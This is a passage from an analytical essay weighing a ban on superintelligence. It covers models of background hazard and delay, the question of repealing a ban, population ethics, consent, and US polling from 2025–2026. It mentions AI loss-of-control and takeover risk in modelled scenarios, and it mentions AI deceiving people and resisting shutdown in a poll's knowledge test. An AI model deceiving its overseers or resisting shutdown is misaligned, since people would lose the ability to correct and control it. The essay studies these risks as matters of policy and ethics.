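| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 9% | 170 years |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years | 50% | 3 months |

*(All waits start from a launch risk of 50 percent.)*

Even a small background hazard makes delay far more harmful than it appeared in 2003. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent justifies a wait of about 20 years, not 20 million. To justify an eighty-year wait, a ban would have to raise the chance from 50 to about 54 percent.

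If the background hazard never falls, civilisation is certain to end eventually, so launching at some point is better than never launching, however dangerous the launch is. This conclusion rests on the strong assumptions that a successful superintelligence would remove every other danger and that humanity can't remove those dangers by itself. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 a year, so a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would come almost entirely from human activity. If governments could halve that hazard every century, humanity would have an 87 percent chance of surviving it forever without superintelligence. A permanent ban could then be the better choice, as long as f was high enough.

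The rule also suggests why governments might launch too soon. A government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would accept a launch risk of 9 percent, ten times the level that is best for humanity in the example. Better safety research could make things worse by lowering the risk just enough for such a government to launch.

The rate of safety progress matters as much as the hazard, and nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises to keep the danger below about 1 percent a month and to delay AI by no more than 12 months. In the paper's scenario, which uses numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of control.

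To keep both promises, the regulator needs enough safety research to cut the final model's danger about 57-fold, or nearly six halvings. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the research would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as this rate assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy. Under one policy, the company does only safety research at first, then carries out the development it would have done anyway while still using its spare computing power for safety. Even if research is only just productive enough for the regulator to keep both promises this way, the risk falls to 8 percent.

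A pause with a fixed end date therefore guarantees the length of the delay but not how safe AI will be afterwards. On the impersonal view, it is better to have a moratorium that lasts until AI reaches a set level of safety, however long that takes, if anyone can measure that level.

### Growing out of danger

In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. In later versions, he and the economist Philip Trammell distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and accumulates for as long as people have it. Transition risk comes from developing a new one.

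If every technology advances at the same pace, faster progress never increases state risk in the long run, because people spend less time in each dangerous stage. If they stop at a dangerous stage, they face the same hazard every year until it kills them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

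This doesn't show that later stages will be safer. Their reason for expecting so is that rich people value safety more. Let A be the most that society could consume and x the share that it allows itself, with the rest given up for safety. The yearly hazard is

δ = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant and β is greater than α. New technology raises the hazard, but society can lower it again by keeping its old level of consumption and spending all the gains on safety. A poor society chooses not to, because it badly needs the consumption. A rich one does, because extra consumption adds little to lives it now has more reason to protect. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, as pollution does in some countries as they get richer, and economists call this shape a Kuznets curve. Humanity can survive indefinitely in this model only if the coefficient of risk aversion, which Jones's models also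 use, is above 1.

In the worked example, today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year, it starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving forever. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology at today's level for eighty years would lower it to about 60 percent. That is a serious loss, but the freeze could still improve humanity's overall chances if it made superintelligence safe enough. It would have to bring the launch risk below 46 percent if that risk is now 50 percent, and below 2.5 percent if it is now 10 percent.

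A ban on advanced AI would give up less than this, because work on vaccines, clean energy and weaker AI could continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccine research while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well be safer than speeding up or slowing down everything. A ban on superintelligence is similarly targeted, so their result about growth in general is weak evidence against it.

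Their results on transition risk are more favourable to a ban. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing it sooner or later doesn't change the total risk, but never developing it avoids that risk. An AI that kills everyone at launch is closer to a transition risk than a state risk. However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress in the newer version that stagnation is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

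The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a single planner sets x. Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that the original model treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. Real governments compete, and each gets only part of the benefit of what it gives up for everyone's safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accepts that the hazard falls as people get richer, but makes the same exception for obstacles such as a lack of coordination. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that bad policy could reverse their result. Growth would make it easier for the United States and China to be cautious, but neither would become cautious unless it trusted the other to do the same.

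### A ban can be repealed

Supporters of a ban can argue that it is the cautious choice under any theory, because a government can repeal a mistaken ban on superintelligence but nobody can undo extinction. Economists make a similar argument about investment. A company that is unsure whether a new factory will be profitable should often wait, because it can build later but can't recover the money once it has built. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that this theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are accelerating. Tan explains this with a model of a race in which each side tries to move first. A country that waits alone may lose its chance to a rival, so only a joint ban preserves both countries' option to build later.

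The argument from reversibility works only if governments lift the ban when they should. The next table shows how likely they must be to lift it on time for a ban to be better than launching today. It uses Binder's model with a background hazard of 0.1 percent and a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, and for now it gives a ban that is never lifted a value of zero.

| Risk if launched today | Length of ban | Chance of a good future if governments lift it on time | Required chance that they do |
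|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years | 97% | 93% |
| 50% | 38 years | 95% | 52% |
| 90% | 43 years | 95% | 11% |

If launching today carries a 10 percent risk, an 8 percent chance that the ban becomes permanent is enough to make launching the better choice. For the ban to be better, the chance that governments lift it on time must be at least 93 percent. If a permanent ban would still preserve half of humanity's potential, that figure falls to about 85 percent, and at a launch risk of 50 percent or more the ban is better however unlikely governments are to lift it on time.

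Lifting the ban late matters much less than never lifting it. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and repeal takes an extra 16 years, as in the earlier example of a divided Congress, humanity's chance of a good future falls only from 95.4 to 94.6 percent, because the launch keeps getting safer during the delay. The same delay harms people now alive far more. The law can slow repeal but can't prevent it forever, so an entrenched statute is a fairly small danger on the impersonal view.

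A government that could not be removed would be more dangerous. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes Ord's idea of a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Such a regime could cause as great a loss as extinction, even if humanity never needed superintelligence. Matthew Barnett fears that a long ban would require a global police state. This concern is therefore especially serious for people who count future generations, although inspecting data centres alone would not require such a state.

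Civilisation might also collapse before anyone lifts the ban. If the background risk of collapse is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of one is 4 percent over 38 years and 63 percent over a thousand. The option of building superintelligence would therefore largely survive a ban of a few decades, but probably not one of a thousand years. Survivors of a collapse might rebuild their technology, but they might not remember why their ancestors had banned superintelligence.

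Supporters of a reversible ban tend to overlook the risk that a reckless government could repeal it. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that officials wrongly lift the ban and let a company build a lethal machine, humanity is in as much danger as if the background hazard had doubled. Making repeal harder lowers this risk but also weakens the option to build advanced AI later, which the ban is supposed to protect.

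### Objections to counting everyone who might live

At today's rate, about five billion people will die in the next eighty years. Even if superintelligence could save them, Bostrom's 2003 formula would favour an eighty-year delay that improved humanity's chances of survival by one in 25 million. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", and critics regard this as a reason to reject utilitarianism. If the possible future is large enough, a tiny change in the odds outweighs any measurable benefit to living people, and nobody can reliably estimate a change as small as one in 25 million. Including a realistic background risk of catastrophe during the delay makes the trade much less extreme but does not remove the underlying problem.

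The deeper dispute is whether a person who never exists has lost anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that making people happy is morally good, but creating more happy people is morally neutral. Most parents would agree that they don't wrong a third child by deciding not to have one. If the same is true of 10^38 potential people, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but it is not a further loss that those potential people never live.

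A strictly person-affecting view also has strange results. As Bostrom points out, almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so it changes which people will be born. On this view, a government that buried leaking nuclear waste would harm nobody born centuries later, because those people would not have existed under a different policy. Most people think burying the waste would be wrong, so their concern for future people must go beyond harm to particular individuals. They can still hold both that whoever lives in the future should live well and that humanity has no duty to fill the supercluster with as many people as possible.

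Another objection is that people may reasonably care less about the distant future. Bostrom says his conclusion survives "some degree" of discounting, but the delay it can justify depends heavily on the rate. At the 3 percent a year that he uses in his 2026 paper, raising the chance of survival from 50 to 51 percent is worth a delay of only eight months. Many philosophers think that a person's date of birth should not affect how much she counts, and would discount only for the chance that she will never exist. Binder's model already includes that chance as the background hazard.

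Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, and argues that believing in high risks tends to weaken the case for reducing them. Suppose each century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction and every century that humanity survives is equally valuable. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to only five, because the same danger returns in the next century. The gain is one century's worth of life, which is large but not astronomical.

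So preventing extinction from AI this century has astronomical value only if later centuries are much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer the Kuznets curve as a reason to expect this, and think their 2024 model avoids Thorstad's criticism of an earlier draft. Binder's model assumes that a successful superintelligence makes the world safe. If superintelligence would not do this, humanity has less to lose from a failed launch than Bostrom's figures suggest, and less to lose from a permanent ban.

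Finally, an impersonal view need not favour humans. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include machines that replaced humanity. If those machines were conscious and lived well, an impersonal view might count human extinction as a much smaller loss, which is close to what Richard Sutton has suggested. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built by present methods to pursue goals that humans would find worthless. If they are wrong about that, their case for a ban has to rest on the people the superintelligence would kill, or on a special concern for human descendants, rather than on an impartial count of all future lives.

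## Consent, and what people say they want

Bostrom's and Binder's models calculate when launching superintelligence would be worth the risk, but not who has the right to take that risk. Bostrom compares the launch to surgery, but a surgeon who was sure that an operation was worth the risk would still have to ask the patient and accept a refusal, even if it seemed foolish. In this comparison, the patients would be the world's eight billion people and the surgeons would be a few companies.

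### Asking the passengers

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a canal bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger refuses. The driver at least asked, whereas Häggström says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives his models might put at risk.

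This case is easy because five minutes is worth almost nothing, whereas AI might cure cancer. In a closer comparison, one of the relatives is having a heart attack and the driver is taking them to hospital. Some families would accept the 1 percent risk and others would not, so the driver has even more reason to ask.

People impose risks on strangers without asking, and in 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a test for when they may. He argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving arguably passes, since pedestrians also use cars and ambulances, and insurance compensates them if a driver hits them. Superintelligence might work to most people's advantage, at least by Bostrom's figures, which give the average person more than 1,000 expected years of life even at a 10 percent risk. But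 the system is harder to call fair when a few companies choose the risk for everyone and insurance could not compensate anyone after extinction.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would not halt AI for an extinction risk below 2 percent, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. Anyone who consented to a 2 percent risk would need to know whether it covered one model or all of them.

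### A request from a cancer patient

On 4 November 2026, the day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The Standard reports that she wanted both at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that a user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because medical research using AI could save his life. Many people are in the position he described, though his own diagnosis is unverified and one of the site's readers doubted it.

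His request makes consent an objection to the ban too. If developers need his permission to risk his life, Congress should arguably need his permission to take away a possible cure.

The Act's pause would probably affect him sooner than its ban. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, even for cancer research, though smaller systems would stay legal. However, most people with stage 4 lung cancer die within two years, so AI would have to find a treatment quickly, and doctors would still have to test it.

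People also dispute whether superintelligence would cure cancer at all. In *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), Center for Humane Technology describes the accusation that anyone who slows AI down "is essentially letting people die", then interviews Emilia Javorsky, a physician who thinks the promise of a cure doesn't hold up under scrutiny. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but she has also lost a parent to cancer. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI learned art and language from billions of real examples, so its success there is a poor guide to how it will do in medicine. These arguments are reasons to think a cure is less likely, but a patient with no other options may reasonably want even a small chance.

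Not everyone at risk of cancer wants the same thing. The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* is by someone who learned at 20 that they had a mutation that carries a very high risk of several cancers, and then went into research on detecting cancer with AI. Nobody can consent to a ban or a launch on behalf of all sick people.

American law gives dying patients little help. Abigail Burroughs died of head and neck cancer in 2001, aged 21, after failing to get experimental drugs. An organisation named after her sued the Food and Drug Administration, and in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled by eight votes to two that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to drugs the agency has not approved. By then, one of the drugs she had wanted was already approved for her type of cancer. In 2018 Congress created a way to get drugs that have passed only the first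 stage of trials. Burroughs would mainly have been risking her own life, which Yudkowsky and Soares think informed volunteers may do. A patient who wants superintelligence has a weaker claim, because it could also kill other people.

### Killing, letting die and blocking a rescue

Many people think killing is worse than letting die. This would favour the ban, because developers whose launch fails will have killed people, though unintentionally, while a ban that delays a cure lets people die of disease.

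In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels challenged this view with a story about two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought they behaved equally badly. But both men wanted a child dead, and supporters of a ban do not want patients to die, so the story has little bearing on them.

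The patient's better argument is that a ban stops other people from trying to save him, which goes beyond letting him die. In the same way, a police officer who holds back a swimmer trying to rescue a drowning child has done more than fail to help.

Officers may stop some rescues, though. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning who finds a man trapped on the narrow road ahead. The driver may not run him over, and an officer would be right to block the car. But an ambulance may go through a red light at a small risk to pedestrians. Building superintelligence is like driving Foot's car if premise 1 is true, and more like driving the ambulance if Ball's figure of 0.01 percent is right.

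The distinction between killing and letting die therefore can't replace an estimate of the risk. But it does suggest that the highest acceptable risk is far below the 97 percent in Bostrom's simplest model, since few people think an ambulance may drive through a crowd whenever it would save slightly more people than it killed.

### Who could agree for everyone?

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict. Häggström accepts Hansson's point that if each person had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affects many people. Hansson also thinks anything less than everyone's consent should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

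A universal veto would also make a ban impossible, since the man who replied to Ansari could veto it. If permitting advanced AI and banning it both required everyone's agreement, governments could do neither, yet one of them has to happen, so someone must choose a default. The best reason for making a ban the default is that governments can reverse it, but that does not help anyone who dies before they do.

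Häggström asks for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he says developers should have the support of "a solid majority of the world's population" before they build superintelligence, but he sets no such condition for a ban.

An American vote could not meet his standard, because the United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. If it voted to build, the other 96 percent would face the risk without having had a say. A vote for a domestic ban imposes less on foreigners, whose own countries could still build. But because American companies lead the field, foreign patients would have to wait longer for any cures. If the government achieved the Act's aim of a worldwide ban, other countries could no longer decide for themselves.

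Even a worldwide vote would not secure everyone's consent. If 60 percent voted to launch, more than three billion people would face a risk of death that they had voted against. Democracies can ask the losing side to accept a result partly because it may win a later vote. Extinction would rule out a later vote, and a dying patient who had voted against a ban that passed would not live to see one.

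### How the question changes the answer

Within two weeks in September 2026, three pollsters asked Americans about halting AI and got very different answers. Public First, polling for Politico, found that 48 percent wanted to pause development to reduce the risks and 31 percent wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also offered the option of slowing down. In that poll, 47 percent preferred to slow down, and only 30 percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Another 14 percent chose the current pace and 5 percent a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies*. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), "very few" people wanted to stop AI completely, and most respondents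 thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China and that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs.

The pollsters used different samples, which may explain some of the gap. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which studies AI regulation, tested wording on a single sample (*AI Toplines*, 2026). It described a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory "guardrails" to the ban by 66 percent to 21. At least two in five respondents must have chosen the ban in the first question but not in the second.

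The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that people were rejecting the absence of rules more than asking for a prohibition. That seems right, but the survey question described the guardrails very favourably, as preventing AI from "evading human control". Supporters of a ban think no available safeguard can do that. The ban would probably have received more support if respondents had been told that the guardrails might fail.

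In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This is the best result for an indefinite moratorium, but people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one mentioned no downsides. The wording of the 2025 Axios Harris poll also favored one answer. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77 percent wanted businesses to get AI right even if that was slower, but the other option was rushing and risking mistakes.

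Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute came closest to separating support for a permanent ban from support for a temporary one. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The institute's headline figure of 64 percent combines the two groups, although they disagree about whether a ban should ever end. Its president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as quoted by the institute. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported fast, unregulated development. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 16 percent favoured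 going ahead, either through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and another 16 percent had mixed views.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found much more support for Sanders and Casar's proposal, but it asked about the temporary pause and the permanent ban together. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* says that 68 percent of likely voters supported the proposal, including 63 percent of Republicans. Respondents couldn't back the pause alone, so the result can't show that two-thirds of voters want a permanent ban.

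*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October poll in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In an AP-NORC poll the same month, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Neither poll asked about a pause or an end date. The table lists the samples, including Quinnipiac's, which comes from Choi's *81% of Americans put AI safety before innovation*.

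| Sponsor or pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (Bryson Gillette) | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
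| AI Policy Institute | Same | Same ban, or guardrails? | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Temporary pause together with a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico (Public First) | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
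| CBS News (YouGov) | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September 2026 | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Slow down, with very few for a complete stop |
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
| Bryson Gillette | US voters, October 2026 | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | Over half opposed |
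| AP-NORC | US adults, October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

*(Questions are paraphrased.)*

### Cures against extinction

None of the questions in the table asks people to weigh a risk of extinction against a medical benefit. When Bryson Gillette asked about the two separately, 58 percent of adults said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent said that the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. These figures add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of people gave both answers, but the survey did not ask them which reason mattered more. Another 23 percent said extinction was a *bad* reason not to develop it. Some of them may not care about extinction, but the double negative probably confused others.

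People who knew more about current AI were more worried. Among those with high knowledge scores, 79 percent considered extinction a good reason not to build advanced AI, compared with 48 percent of those with low scores. However, the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so high scorers may simply have read more warnings.

Häggström predicts that if pollsters asked people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, the typical answer would be below 1 percent, and many would find the question insane. A survey could test this guess. For example, it could offer three options: (1) build now, with a 10 percent chance that everyone dies; (2) wait 20 years, during which about 1.2 billion people would die at today's rate, and then build with a 1 percent chance that everyone dies; or (3) never build. The answers would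 still depend on whether people believed the numbers, but they would be better evidence about consent than another question about whether AI is moving too fast.

Everyone in these samples was American, so they say nothing about whether the rest of the world would consent.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, many Americans voted on measures about AI data centres, and most voted against the data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. It attributes the backlash mainly to local effects such as power bills and noise. One reader commented on the article that they wanted data centres kept away from homes and made to pay for their electricity, but added, "I don't want AI banned."

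Surveys support this reading. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61 percent of respondents opposed new data centres nearby, up 12 points in a few months, while broader views of AI hardly changed. In a poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 18 percent named water use as a major concern and 18 percent named energy, while 14 percent said their main concern was AI itself. The ballot measures are therefore weak evidence of what voters think about AI research. A company that loses a local vote can also build the same data centre in another state.

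Some of the opposition to data centres seems to be about unregulated AI rather than local nuisance. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning a local data centre fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative to a ban included rules on AI safety, security and jobs, even though those rules would do nothing about noise or electricity bills.
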